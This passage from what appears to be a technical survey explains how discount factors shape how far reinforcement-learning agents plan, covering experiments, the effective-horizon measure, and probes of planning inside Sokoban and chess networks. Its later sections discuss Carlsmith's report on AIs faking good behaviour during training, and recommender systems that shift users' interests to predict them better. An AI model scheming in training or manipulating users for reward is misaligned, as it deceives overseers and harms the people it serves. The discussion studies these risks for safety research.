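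The agent must have failed to learn this, possibly because failures were rare in its training data. DQN learned from a store of its latest 50,000 steps, or about six episodes. Once the policy stopped servicing bearings, that store would contain about 37 failures, and only about one training batch in 20 would include any. The agent would also need examples of what happens when it services a bearing just in time, and these would be rarer still. Lee and colleagues list exploration and the make-up of the stored data among other possible causes, but didn't test them separately.

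The PPO results are further evidence that the discount factor is not the whole explanation. With the same γ = 0.99 and a penalty of 10,000, PPO averaged 1.2 failures, although this rose to 3.8 when the lifetimes of serviced bearings were random.

### A task where zero works best

In some tasks, a longer horizon brings no benefit. In *Enrichment-Oriented Virtual Screening of Perovskite Solar Cells through Reinforcement Learning*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained agents to propose recipes for solar cells. A fixed model predicted each recipe's efficiency as a percentage, and the reward was the change in predicted efficiency from the previous recipe. Each action specified a complete recipe, so one choice didn't restrict the next.

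They trained PPO, a recurrent version of PPO, and trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a related method that limits each policy update more strictly. Each ran once at γ = 0 and once at γ = 0.99, for about 820,000 steps, with episodes of at most 200 steps. The table gives the approximate average score of the last recipe in an episode.

| Method | γ = 0, start to end of training | γ = 0.99, start to end of training |
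|---|---|---|
| PPO | 19.3 to 31.1 | 19.8 to 19.6 |
| Recurrent PPO | 19.4 to 31.9 | 19.5 to 19.6 |
| TRPO | 19.5 to 27.9 | 19.3 to 20.1 |

The discounted objective can't explain this difference. Write R₀ for the score at the start and R₁, R₂ and so on for the scores of the proposed recipes. If the episode never ended, the discounted return would be

(R₁ − R₀) + γ(R₂ − R₁) + γ²(R₃ − R₂) + … = −R₀ + (1−γ)(R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …)

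For any γ below 1, the best policy is to propose the highest-scoring recipe at every step.

Learning is much harder at γ = 0.99, because a good recipe raises the score that the next one has to beat. Suppose random recipes score 20 on average, the current one scores 20, and the agent proposes one that scores 25. The immediate reward is 5. If the next recipe is random, its expected reward is −5, or −4.95 after discounting, so the net benefit is only 0.05.

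Zheng and colleagues derive the same result for a nearly random policy. If μ is the average score and R(a) is the score of the new recipe, the one-step prediction error is about

(1−γ) × (R(a) − μ)

The part that depends on the action is therefore 100 times smaller at γ = 0.99 than at γ = 0. PPO usually rescales its advantage estimates, so the updates need not be 100 times smaller, but rescaling also enlarges any errors in the critic's predictions. For example, an error of 0.1 is 2% of a benefit of 5 but twice a benefit of 0.05.

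The critic fit its training targets more closely at the discount factor that worked less well. It explained 92–94% of the variation in its targets at γ = 0.99, where the policies hardly improved, and only 36–50% at γ = 0. Zheng and colleagues present the shrinking signal as a possible mechanism, but they can't rule out other causes because they ran each setting only once and didn't retune for γ = 0.99. For instance, a strong entropy bonus may have helped keep the two PPO policies random, although TRPO had no such bonus and also improved very little.

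### How discounting penalises length

When the agent can choose when to stop, γ also affects how long its episodes last. *Learning from Expert Factors* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2025) studied agents that write formulas one symbol at a time to predict stock returns. The agent is rewarded only when the formula is complete, based on how well its predictions correlate with the market data.

If a formula of T symbols earns r(T) on average and one more symbol would raise this to r(T+1), the discounted objective favours stopping when

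r(T) > γ r(T+1)

At γ = 0.9, an extra symbol must raise the correlation by at least 11% to be worthwhile. Five extra symbols must raise it by at least 69%, for example from 0.050 to 0.085. At γ = 1, any improvement is enough. The bias against extra symbols remains when code omits the factor γᵗ from the policy update, because the agent still compares a reward now with a discounted reward later.

Zhao and colleagues tested γ = 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 0.99 and 1 with five seeds each on the 300 stocks of a major Chinese index. γ = 1 gave the highest correlation during training, both for ordinary PPO and for their own method, which adds rewards for resembling formulas written by experts. Ordinary PPO gives the fairer comparison, because they designed the added rewards for γ = 1. The result agrees with their proof, but the higher correlation doesn't by itself show that longer formulas were the reason.

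Language-model agents face the same incentive when they work in turns and get a single reward for success at the end. Suppose an agent can make a quick attempt that takes 5 turns or a careful one that takes 20 and succeeds 90% of the time. If the developer applies γ once per turn, the discounted objective favours the quick attempt whenever its success rate is above the level in the last column:

| γ per turn | Weight of a success after 20 turns | Success rate above which 5 turns are better |
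|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.36 | 42% |
| 0.99 | 0.82 | 77% |
| 0.995 | 0.90 | 83% |
| 1 | 1 | 90% |

At γ = 0.95, an agent that maximises this objective would choose a method that fails more than half the time over a slower one that nearly always works, because a late success counts for less under the objective. The agent would make this choice even if it could learn from a reward 20 turns away.

Methods that compare attempts within a group, such as GRPO, can turn this preference into a penalty for correct work. Suppose four attempts all succeed, three in 10 turns and one in 20. If the developer discounts each final reward at 0.95 per turn, the rewards are 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.36, with an average of 0.54. The longer attempt is 0.18 below average, so the update makes its actions less likely even though it succeeded.

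Discounting is an awkward way to shorten attempts, which developers may want to do because each turn takes time and computation. If failure earns 0, discounting gives the agent no reason to abandon a hopeless attempt early. If failure earns −1, discounting rewards the agent for failing slowly. With a discount factor of 0.95, a failure after 10 turns counts as −0.60, but one after 20 turns counts as only −0.36. Subtracting a small fixed penalty for every turn would discourage wasted turns in both cases.

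The time step to which a discount factor applies matters as much as its value. If a turn contains 500 tokens, a discount of 0.95 per turn is equivalent to about 0.9999 per token. Applying 0.95 per token instead would give a reward one turn away almost no weight.

### Discounts that change with the state

Discounting only between turns is a simple case of a *state-dependent discount*. γ is 1 within a turn and 0.95 at the boundary, and the weight of a later reward is the product of all the discounts along the way. A designer could do the same in the warehouse by discounting once per delivery rather than once per step, so that a long drive doesn't reduce the weight of a valuable parcel's reward.

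When γ depends on the state, an agent can change how much it discounts by choosing which states to visit. Suppose γ is 0.5 in the loading bay and 1 everywhere else. A cart that expects a penalty of 20 when a wheel breaks can halve the discounted penalty by passing through the bay first. The wheel still breaks, so the detour improves only the training objective. A single γ for every state gives the cart no reason to choose a route for its discount, although it still rewards the cart for delaying the breakdown.

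### The experiments side by side

The best discount factor doesn't simply rise with task length. The table separates causes that the experiments tested from those that remain conjecture.

| Experiment | Task length | γ values | Best γ | Likely cause | Evidence for the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, ordinary PPO | Up to 2,000 steps | 0.99, 0.9975, 1 | Below 1 | Critic learns poorly from noisy returns | Tested by changing the critic |
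| Li and colleagues, changed critic, TimedTSP | Up to 2,000 steps | 0.99, 1 | 1 | Discounted objective neglects later zones | Tested by scoring policies with both discounts |
| Nguyen and colleagues, double DQN, ordinary reward | About 67 steps at n = 50, 150 at n = 100, longer for larger n | 0.9 to 1 | 0.9998 or 1 | Longer horizon, better exploration or both | Conjecture; the shifted reward also helped at 0.99 |
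| Nguyen and colleagues, double DQN, shifted reward | As above | 0.9 to 1 | 0.99 | Larger values or a changed objective | Conjecture |
| Lee and colleagues, DQN | 8,000 steps, with first failures after 515 to 2,803 | 0.99, 0.999 | No clear difference | Too few useful examples of failures and timely services | Conjecture |
| Zheng and colleagues, three methods | Up to 200 steps | 0, 0.99 | 0 | Each gain is almost cancelled by the next reward | Derived for a nearly random policy, not tested separately |
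| Zhao and colleagues, PPO | One formula, written symbol by symbol | 0.5 to 1 | 1 | Lower γ favours stopping early | Proved for the objective; its share of the measured effect is conjecture |

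## How far ahead trained policies need to look, and do look

Varying γ shows which setting works best, but not how far ahead the agent has to look. In some tasks, every good move also leaves the agent better placed for whatever comes next, so it can find the best move by comparing its immediate options, however long the task lasts. An agent trained on such a task may never learn to plan ahead, whatever its γ.

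### What random play reveals

Laidlaw and colleagues measured how much look-ahead common benchmarks require. Their dataset, BRIDGE, contains 155 deterministic problems: 67 from Atari games, 55 from Procgen (a set of video games with computer-generated levels) and 33 from small grid worlds. Episodes last 10 to 200 steps. They listed every state an agent could reach, tens of millions in some games, so they could calculate values exactly.

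For each action, they calculated the average total reward if the agent took that action and then acted at random until the episode ended. In 104 of the 155 problems, always taking the action with the highest average was optimal. They also trained PPO on every problem for 5 million steps:

| Is it optimal to pick the action that random play ranks highest? | PPO found an optimal policy | PPO did not |
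|---|---|---|
| Yes (104 problems) | 80 | 24 |
| No (51 problems) | 15 | 36 |

PPO solved 77% of the first group and 29% of the second.

Random play earns little, but its average score after each option can still be enough to rank the options correctly. If the cart's shortcut always breaks a wheel 600 steps later, a cart driving at random scores 19 points less, on average, after taking the shortcut than after avoiding it, so comparing the two averages is enough to reject the shortcut.

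The ranking fails when an option is good only if the moves after it are chosen well. Suppose the cart can finish safely for a reward of 1 or enter a narrow aisle, where one of three moves earns 3 and the other two lose 3. A random move in the aisle earns −1 on average, so the safe finish looks better. Searching one step further reveals the move that earns 3.

### The GORP algorithm and its effective horizon

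Laidlaw and colleagues turned this idea into a learning algorithm called Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP). It has two settings, the look-ahead depth k and the number of random runs m. With A actions to choose from, it works as follows:

1. At the first step of the episode, list every possible sequence of k actions. There are Aᵏ of them.
2. For each sequence, run m episodes that begin with it and continue at random to the end. Average their total rewards.
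3. Find the sequence with the highest average and keep only its first action.
4. Move to the next step, replay the actions kept so far, and repeat the search from there.

After T rounds, GORP has chosen an action for each of the episode's T steps. Each round runs Aᵏm episodes of T steps, so the total is T²Aᵏm steps. One can write this as T²Aᴴ, where

H = k + log_A(m)

The *effective horizon* is the smallest H across all depths k, with m at each depth just large enough to give GORP at least a 50% chance of finding an optimal policy.

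Suppose there are three actions. If a depth of 1 requires 243 (3⁵) random runs per sequence, then H = 1 + 5 = 6. If a depth of 2 requires only 9 (3²), then H = 2 + 2 = 4. If no other depth gives a lower H, the effective horizon is 4, with 2 from the steps the algorithm searches ahead and 2 from the number of random runs.

A problem can therefore have a long effective horizon even when searching one step ahead is enough to find the right action. For example, a task might have ten steps, three possible actions at each step and a reward of 1 for a single correct sequence. Random play completes that sequence on average once in 3⁹ = 19,683 attempts after the right first action, and never after a wrong one. One-step search can identify the right first action, but it needs so many runs that the effective horizon is close to the full ten steps.

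The first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway are an intermediate case. A depth of 1 is enough, and Laidlaw and colleagues calculate an upper bound of 10.2 on the effective horizon. With three actions, that corresponds to about 24,500 random runs per action. PPO and DQN both solved it in fewer than 1.5 million steps, whereas the worst-case formula for a 50-step problem gives more than 10²⁵ steps.

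### Why shallow search is not heavy discounting

The "effective horizon" does not limit which rewards count. GORP's random runs continue to the end of the episode, and Laidlaw and colleagues set γ to 1, so a reward at the last step counts as much as one at the first. The look-ahead depth limits only how many actions GORP tries in every combination before it switches to random play.

In the shortcut example, a depth of 1 is enough even though the breakdown comes 600 steps later. If the other rewards in the shift have a variance of 1,000, then 15 random runs for each option identify the better one about 95% of the time, regardless of the delay. With γ = 0.99, the shortcut would wrongly look better, and more runs would only make the cart more likely to choose it.

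Laidlaw and colleagues make the same point with two versions of a task. In the first, each right action earns 1 immediately until the agent makes a mistake. In the second, the agent receives the same total at the end of the episode. If there are three actions to choose from at each step, a right first action followed by random play earns about 1.5 on average in both versions, and a wrong first action earns nothing. So the effective horizon is equally short in both, even though the second version delays all reward until the end.

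An older measure, the *effective planning window*, ignores rewards beyond a fixed number of steps. In the version with delayed rewards, the window has to cover the whole episode. Across BRIDGE, data requirements calculated from the window had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the number of steps PPO needed, compared with 0.81 for the effective horizon. Predictions from the window were typically wrong by a factor of about 110,000, compared with 31 for the effective horizon.

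Laidlaw and colleagues also added intermediate rewards to the grid worlds without changing the optimal policies. The effective horizon predicted the resulting change in PPO's data needs better than the planning window did, with a correlation of 0.48 against 0.20. For DQN, the planning window predicted the change better, with a correlation of 0.70 against 0.35.

All these measurements describe the problems, not the trained policies. Nobody inspected the PPO policies to see whether they looked one step ahead, and a trained network may find good actions in some other way. The episodes were also fairly short, partly because Laidlaw and colleagues had to keep the number of states manageable. In full-length Atari games, where they couldn't calculate the effective horizon, GORP beat both PPO and DQN in two of seven games and one of them in three more.

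### Adding chance

GORP learns a fixed list of actions, which is of little use if the same action can lead to different states. In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) therefore extended the analysis to problems that involve chance. They changed the BRIDGE problems so that each step had a 25% chance of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. In more than half of the changed problems, the agent could still get within 5% of the best possible score by following the random policy's values. Many others needed a depth of 2 to 5.

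Their new algorithm, SQIRL, also explores at random. It trains a neural network to predict the total reward from random play, so it doesn't need to revisit exactly the same state many times. When the depth k is above 1, it then improves these predictions with k−1 rounds of bootstrapping, each of which assumes that the agent picks the best action at one more step.

The *stochastic effective horizon* replaces the count of random runs with a measure of how close the options are:

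H = k + log_A(1/Δ²)

Here Δ is the smallest difference in value between the best and next-best actions in any state, with total reward scaled between 0 and 1. With three actions and a depth of 1, a difference of 0.1 gives a horizon of about 5.2, and a difference of 0.01 gives about 9.4. The smaller difference requires 100 times as much data, as does an effect a tenth as large in the signal-to-noise calculation for policy gradients.

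Of the 155 changed problems, PPO solved 96, DQN 76, SQIRL 69 and GORP 26. SQIRL solved 85% of the problems that both PPO and DQN could solve, and none of those on which both failed. SQIRL had an advantage because Laidlaw and colleagues tuned its depth and amount of data for each problem. But they never used a depth above 5, so random exploration and a shallow search were enough for many problems that standard algorithms can solve.

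### Testing a policy's choices

A trained policy may look more or less far ahead than its task requires. One way to measure how far ahead it looks is to vary the delay or size of a consequence and see whether its choice changes.

Suppose a display tells the cart how many steps will pass before the shortcut breaks a wheel and how large the penalty will be, and its training included a wide range of both. The shortcut still earns one extra parcel. A tester increases the delay until the cart starts taking the shortcut. If the cart maximises a discounted return, it switches at the delay d where

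penalty × γᵈ = 1

With a penalty of 20 and γ = 0.99, that is about 298 steps. One such measurement doesn't reveal how the cart weighs the future, because very different rules can give the same switching point. Repeating the test with a penalty of 200 distinguishes them:

| How the cart weighs a penalty after d steps | Switches at, for a penalty of 20 | Switches at, for a penalty of 200 |
|---|---|---|
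| By 0.99ᵈ | 298 steps | 527 steps |
| By 1/(1 + 0.064d) | 298 steps | about 3,100 steps |
| In full up to 298 steps, then not at all | 298 steps | 298 steps |

With exponential discounting, a penalty ten times as large moves the switching point by a fixed number of steps, here 229, and the tester can calculate γ from that shift. The γ inferred from the cart's behaviour may differ from the training discount because λ, errors in the critic and limited data also affect the policy.

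This test needs the display because a policy network doesn't normally take the reward function as an input. If the tester only changed the penalty in the code from 20 to 200, the cart would behave as before until someone retrained it. Retraining would produce a different policy, so the test would measure what the training procedure can learn rather than how far ahead the original policy looked.

Even a clear switch can have more than one explanation. A cart that avoids the rough floor whenever the display shows a low number may have learned a simple rule that happened to earn reward in training. Testing the cart with delays and penalties outside the training range can help expose such a rule, but a failure there might only mean that the network generalises poorly. Some training set-ups also reward effects on later episodes, which could make an agent with a low γ appear patient.

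### Working backwards from behaviour to γ

Inverse methods start with observed behaviour and calculate which objectives would explain it. Tasdighi Kalat, Sankaranarayanan and Trivedi's *What is your discount factor?* considers the case where the observer knows the rewards and how actions change the state, but not γ. In its simplest example, an agent can take 1 now and nothing afterwards, or nothing now and 1 at every later step. The second option is worth γ/(1−γ), so the two are equal at γ = 0.5. Taking the immediate reward therefore shows only that the agent's γ is at most 0.5, and waiting shows only that it is at least 0.5.

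A complete policy gives more information because it specifies an action for every state, but it too is normally optimal for a range of discounts. Finding that range by comparing the policy with every alternative is impractical, since ten states with three actions each allow 59,049 policies. Smallwood showed in 1966 that when the optimal policy changes as γ rises, the old and new policies differ in only one state. Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues use this result to compare the observed policy with only the 20 alternatives that differ from it in a single state. Their algorithm calculates the values of γ at which each alternative is as good as the observed policy, then checks whether the observed policy is optimal between those values.

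The answer can be two or more separate ranges, as in the fork where an agent with a very low γ and one with a very high γ make the same choice.

Observing the agent in several environments narrows the range of possible γ. In Denis's example with a reward of 0.01 for staying put, an agent that walks a 500-step corridor but refuses one of 1,000 steps must have γ between about 0.991 and 0.995. Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues simulated agents with γ = 0.9 and changed the rewards and transitions 20 times. In problems with 10 to 100 states, the widest remaining range was 0.87 to 0.91.

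These results depend on the agent finding an optimal policy after every change, and real training may not produce one. For example, Lee and colleagues' DQN agents let most of their bearings fail at the highest penalty, although servicing the bearings was the better choice under the agents' training objectives. An inverse method that assumed optimal behaviour could explain those failures only with a γ below about 0.003, far below either training discount. Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues extend their method to near-optimal policies, but allowing for mistakes generally widens the range of possible discounts.

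### When the rewards are also unknown

If the observer doesn't know the rewards either, behaviour alone can't determine γ. A cart that always avoids the shortcut may be looking ahead to the breakdown or, as in the earlier example, only avoiding the jolts.

*On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2023) gives a general formula for the rewards that make an observed policy optimal. The formula has a solution for every γ between 0 and 1. In the simplest solution, the agent gets 0 for taking the observed action in each state and −1 for any other action, so the observed policy is optimal however much the agent discounts the future.

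An observer therefore has to assume something about the rewards, for example that they depend only on delivered parcels and broken wheels. Xu and colleagues assume that one action in each state has a strictly higher immediate reward than the others. They then choose the reward function and γ together by cross-validation, keeping the pair whose policy best matches held-out demonstrations.

The γ chosen in this way may be lower than the expert's true discount. Xu and colleagues derive a bound similar to the planning-loss bound of Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, with the number of states in the demonstrations in place of the sample size. A lower γ can therefore work better here too when data is limited. If an inverse method returns γ = 0.9, the expert may be short-sighted, or the observer may have too little data to support a higher value.

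### Plans inside a Sokoban network

Behaviour can't show whether an agent considers later moves or follows a rule that has the same effect, so some researchers examine the network itself. Many use Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto marked targets. It can't pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a recurrent network that had learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in simulator or search routine. They trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity. For every square on the board, one probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off that square, if it ever did. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter the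 square. The predictions covered the rest of the episode and were much better than those of similar probes that were given only the board.

Together, the predictions form a route for each box. Bush and colleagues saw these routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, sometimes several at once. The network also replaced routes that turned out to be blocked. When they made the agent stand still for five steps at the start, its predicted routes became more accurate.

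A probe can read information that a network never uses, so they also altered the network's activity to see whether its behaviour changed. They designed puzzles with a short and a long route, and added the probe's signals for the long route to the network's activity. The agent then walked the long way and still solved the puzzle in 90–99% of attempts, depending on the layer they altered, compared with about 30% for random signals of similar strength. Making it push a box the long way succeeded in 56–81% of attempts, compared with 4–32% for random signals.

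Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, measured how far such plans extend. Their probe predicted the direction of box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Altering the network's activity to change a box's direction worked 49% of the time on hard puzzles. The success rate was 83% when they counted an attempt as successful if the box could be redirected in any of the three other directions, because the network often did not make pushes that would obviously trap a box.

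We can't infer the training discount from a 50-step plan. In this version of the game, each step gives a reward of −0.1, placing a box on a target gives 1, and finishing the puzzle gives 10. Even at γ = 0.9, the finishing reward would add about 0.05 to the discounted return from 50 steps away. If two moves were otherwise equal, the agent should choose the one that leads to a solution. A network could therefore benefit from a long plan even if its objective gave distant rewards little weight.

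How far ahead this network looks also depends on how long it computes. Taufeeque and colleagues found that giving it six extra steps of thinking time at the start raised its success rate by 4.7%. In some puzzles where placing the first box too soon can block the rest, the network without extra time placed it about four steps too early. Six extra steps prevented this mistake, with the same parameters and training discount. The network had also learned to gain time by walking in circles before a push it couldn't undo, and its plan changed 60% faster while it circled.

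*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later study of the same network, found the plan stored in individual channels, each a grid of numbers that covers the board. A high number on a square means the agent will move, or push a box, from that square in the channel's direction. Some channels predicted moves up to about 10 steps ahead, and others predicted later moves, up to the end of the episode. If two boxes had to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel held the later move until the first box had passed.

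The researchers erased what these channels had stored from earlier steps to test how much the network relied on them. Erasing all 59 channels that held parts of the plan reduced the success rate by 58%, compared with 11% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 still reduced it by 41%, so the larger number of channels explains little of the difference.

The network builds a route one square at a time, continuing in the same direction or turning if the way ahead is blocked. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a failed route and erase its last few steps so that another route can take over. The 2024 study found little evidence that the network compares complete plans by their expected value. The later analysis shows that it can revise a route without such a comparison, because stronger segments suppress weaker ones that conflict with them.

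Taufeeque and colleagues also lengthened the network's plans directly, without further training or a change to γ. They multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4. In a single demonstration, the network, which had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, then solved a 40 × 40 puzzle.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program that normally combines a neural network with an explicit search through possible moves. They switched off the search and examined only the network, which chooses a move in a single pass.

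They selected 22,500 difficult puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. In each, one sequence of moves was clearly best for both sides. They counted each player's turn as a separate move, so the third move is the player's next turn after the opponent's reply. If the network looks ahead, information about the third move should affect its choice of the first.

To test this, they made a small change to the position that altered the right answer, then copied the network's activity for one square from the changed position into its calculation for the original. Doing this for the square where the third move would end reduced the odds of the correct first move about as much as a fall in its probability from 50% to 13%. Apart from the changed square and the one where the first move would end, the most influential of the other squares had a much smaller effect.

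They also found a component that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Blocking that one connection had a large effect in more than 10% of the puzzles. A simple probe identified the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

This look-ahead of two moves is not comparable to a nominal horizon. This version of the network learned by imitating an earlier version's searches, so its look-ahead may come from the moves those searches chose rather than from a discount on its own rewards. The network also estimates the probability of a win, draw or loss, so, like GORP, it can combine a short look-ahead with an evaluation that covers the rest of the game.

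The measured depth also depends on the test. Jenner and colleagues concentrated on the third move of one best line. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, followed longer lines and found that the network could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. The network also considered alternative lines, and how far it looked ahead varied greatly with the position. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes the chess and Sokoban findings as "task-specific and horizon-bound". This caution is fair for the figure of two moves but applies less well to the Sokoban probes, whose predictions ran to the end of the episode.

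A network may look ahead correctly and still choose a different move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner and colleagues' tests on puzzles that Leela "forgets", where the correct move keeps only a small share of the final probability. The paper concludes that look-ahead still works in these puzzles, but learned preferences about which moves to play override it. A probe could then find the winning continuation inside a network that plays another move.

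## When training rewards consequences beyond the discount

A low discount factor doesn't guarantee a short-sighted policy. At γ = 0, the training algorithm credits each action only with the reward from the same step, but later consequences can still influence training if, for example, a second algorithm selects the agents that end up with the most reward, or an overseer rewards actions for the results they are likely to have.

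### A gift to tomorrow's agent

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a test in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training. Each day, an agent either takes a reward of 1 for itself (defects) or gives a reward of 10 to the next day's agent (cooperates). An agent that always cooperates earns 10 a day, and one that always defects earns 1. The discounted objective favours cooperation whenever 10γ exceeds 1, so an agent trained at γ = 0 should defect.

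In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) ran a version of this test with different payoffs. Defecting raises today's reward by 0.5 and lowers tomorrow's by 1, so permanent cooperation earns 0 a day and permanent defection earns −0.5. The agent can't see what it did the day before. Krueger and colleagues wanted the agents to defect because they were worried about systems such as news recommenders, which can improve their accuracy by making their users more predictable. A truly myopic recommender would gain nothing from changing its users, because the benefit comes later.

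A plain policy gradient does learn to defect. Today's reward includes yesterday's gift, so one might expect the update to reinforce the kind of policy that gives gifts. Carlsmith raises this possibility and leaves it open, but a short calculation rules it out. In his version of the test, an agent that cooperates half the time earns 5.5 a day on average, which serves as the baseline:

| Yesterday | Today | Today's reward | Reward minus the average |
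|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | Cooperates | 10 | +4.5 |
| Cooperated | Defects | 11 | +5.5 |
| Defected | Cooperates | 0 | −5.5 |
| Defected | Defects | 1 | −4.5 |

A gift strengthens whichever action the agent takes that day, and a missing gift weakens it. These effects cancel on average, leaving cooperation 0.5 below the baseline and defection 0.5 above it. They cancel under any policy, because the agent receives the gift before it acts. Past rewards drop out of the exact policy gradient for the same reason.

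Krueger and colleagues used REINFORCE, the most basic policy-gradient algorithm, with a single-parameter policy. At γ = 0, their agents almost never learned to cooperate.

### How averaging can sustain cooperation

Q-learning can give a different result at the same γ. With γ = 0, the Q value of an action estimates only its immediate reward. Krueger and colleagues calculated it as the average of all the rewards the agent had received on days when it took that action. The agent usually picked the action with the higher average but chose at random 10% of the time.

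These averages mix days that began with a gift and days that didn't. In Carlsmith's version, the average for cooperating is 10 times the share of cooperative days that followed a cooperative day. The average for defecting is 1 plus 10 times the share of defecting days that followed a cooperative day. Defecting is better by 1 on any given day, but the averages are equal if cooperative days follow cooperation 10 percentage points more often than defecting days do.

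Such a balance can maintain itself. While the agent mostly cooperates, an occasional random defection earns 11 and raises the average for defecting. Once defecting looks better, the agent defects several days in a row. Only the first of these days follows a day of cooperation and earns 11, so the average for defecting falls and the agent returns to cooperating.

In the experiment by Krueger and colleagues, 10 of 30 agents learned to cooperate most of the time, typically on 80–90% of days. Their Q values for cooperating and defecting both stayed near −0.07. Given the experiment's payoffs, these values imply that about 93% of cooperative days and 43% of defecting days came after a cooperative day. An agent with those proportions would cooperate about 86% of the time, which matches the observed behaviour. The other agents settled on defection, with Q values of about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92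 for cooperating.

Krueger and colleagues started each agent with an artificial memory of a bad outcome from defecting and set the previous day's action to cooperation. Without a start like this, the agents always learned to defect. Cooperation lasted for 50,000 steps in longer runs, but nobody has proved that it would last indefinitely. The experiment shows that γ = 0 doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, but it doesn't suggest that Q-learning often fails in this way.

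### Selection among many agents

Population-based training produces cooperation more robustly. It trains many agents in parallel and compares them at regular intervals. Each time, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of agents from the best 20% and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate.

Krueger and colleagues applied a selection step to agents that each trained with REINFORCE at γ = 0, comparing the agents' rewards on the last day of each interval. In Carlsmith's version of the test, an agent that had been cooperating would earn 10 that day, and one that had been defecting would earn 1. REINFORCE compares two actions on the same day, after any gift has arrived, whereas the selection step compares whole policies, so an agent's score includes the results of its earlier actions. Selection can therefore favour cooperation while every individual update favours defection.

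Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents. The agents often learned to cooperate, but only when the population was large enough and the intervals between rounds of selection were short enough. A large population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative agent, and short intervals give REINFORCE less time to undo the effect of selection.

Some cooperation appeared even when selection happened after every step, so a longer scoring period can't be the whole explanation. An agent that has just switched to defecting earns 0.5, more than the cooperators' 0, but from the next day it earns −0.5 and becomes a candidate for replacement. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also exploits the correlation between an agent's present policy and its past actions. In a control experiment, they replaced population-based training with an outer REINFORCE loop that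 maximised total reward over each interval, and cooperation then appeared only when the interval was longer than one step.

One proposed remedy is *context swapping*, which moves the agents between copies of the environment. If an agent cooperates today, the benefit goes to a different agent that enters that copy tomorrow. Cooperation then raises a competitor's score, so selection no longer favours it. Context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level without selection, though cooperation still reached 20% in populations of ten with selection after every step. It also prevented Q-learning agents from cooperating most of the time.

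Context swapping worked less well in a simulated news service. Each article it showed increased users' interest in similar articles, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner, but it also changed the users' interests and the mix of users faster. Above 60% accuracy, the selected recommenders had changed the users more than equally accurate ones trained without selection, so better predictions don't fully explain the extra change. Context swapping didn't noticeably reduce this effect. Krueger and colleagues think the method was unsuitable because the copies of the service diverged and came to need different recommendations.

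Researchers also apply selection when they try several training methods and keep the one that works best. Carlsmith mentions this case but expects such selection to be generally much weaker than gradient descent.

### What counts as an episode

In these experiments, a "day" is an episode only by the designers' choice. Carlsmith distinguishes this *intuitive episode* from the *incentivized episode*, the period after an action over which training directly pushes the model to optimise consequences. If training runs from January to July, the incentivized episode can last at most six months, since no update could have depended on anything later, and it may be much shorter. It was one day for the REINFORCE agents but several days with population-based training.

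The incentivized episode is roughly what the training horizon measures. Finding its length requires examining every process that changes or selects the policy, including any outside the main training loop.

Carlsmith also argues that training, by definition, doesn't directly push a model towards goals that extend beyond the incentivized episode, and he gives this as a reason to doubt that such goals would arise naturally. In a reply published with Carlsmith's text, a reader objects that the definition can't support this conclusion, because updates caused by events within an episode can still favour long-term goals. A developer could, for instance, reward behaviour that suggests concern for the distant future, or use a tool to detect such concern inside the network and reward it. Training could also favour long-term goals without anyone intending it, because good performance within an episode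 may make some of them more likely.

This objection doesn't refute the causal part of Carlsmith's claim. If training ends in July, a wheel breaking in August can't affect the updates. But training could still favour behaviour that protects the wheel in August.

Carlsmith accepts much of this. He describes a company that rewards a model for actions that seem likely to increase long-term profit. If the company's judgement is good enough, the model might earn the most reward by actually pursuing long-term profit. He agrees that it would be natural to say that training pushes the model towards that goal, but he still calls the goal "beyond-episode" because the later profits don't affect the updates. The remaining disagreement is about how reassuring a short incentivized episode should be. The reply offers no measurements to support its expectation that indirect pressure will be common, so the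 objection refutes the argument from the definition but doesn't show how often long-term goals arise.

### Later words that train earlier computation

A language model trained to predict the next token has no rewards or discount factor. Carlsmith warns that treating each prediction as a separate episode would be misleading. In a transformer, the standard network for language models, later positions can read the internal results computed at earlier ones. The error at a later token therefore depends partly on the earlier computation, and training adjusts that computation to reduce the later error.

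The total error is the sum of the errors at all positions. If L(j) is the average error at position j, the gradient for the computation at position i is

∇ᵢL(i) + ∇ᵢL(i+1) + ∇ᵢL(i+2) + …

where ∇ᵢ is the slope with respect to the parameters as the network uses them at position i. Only the first term concerns the current prediction. Ordinary training gives the others equal weight, without a discount.

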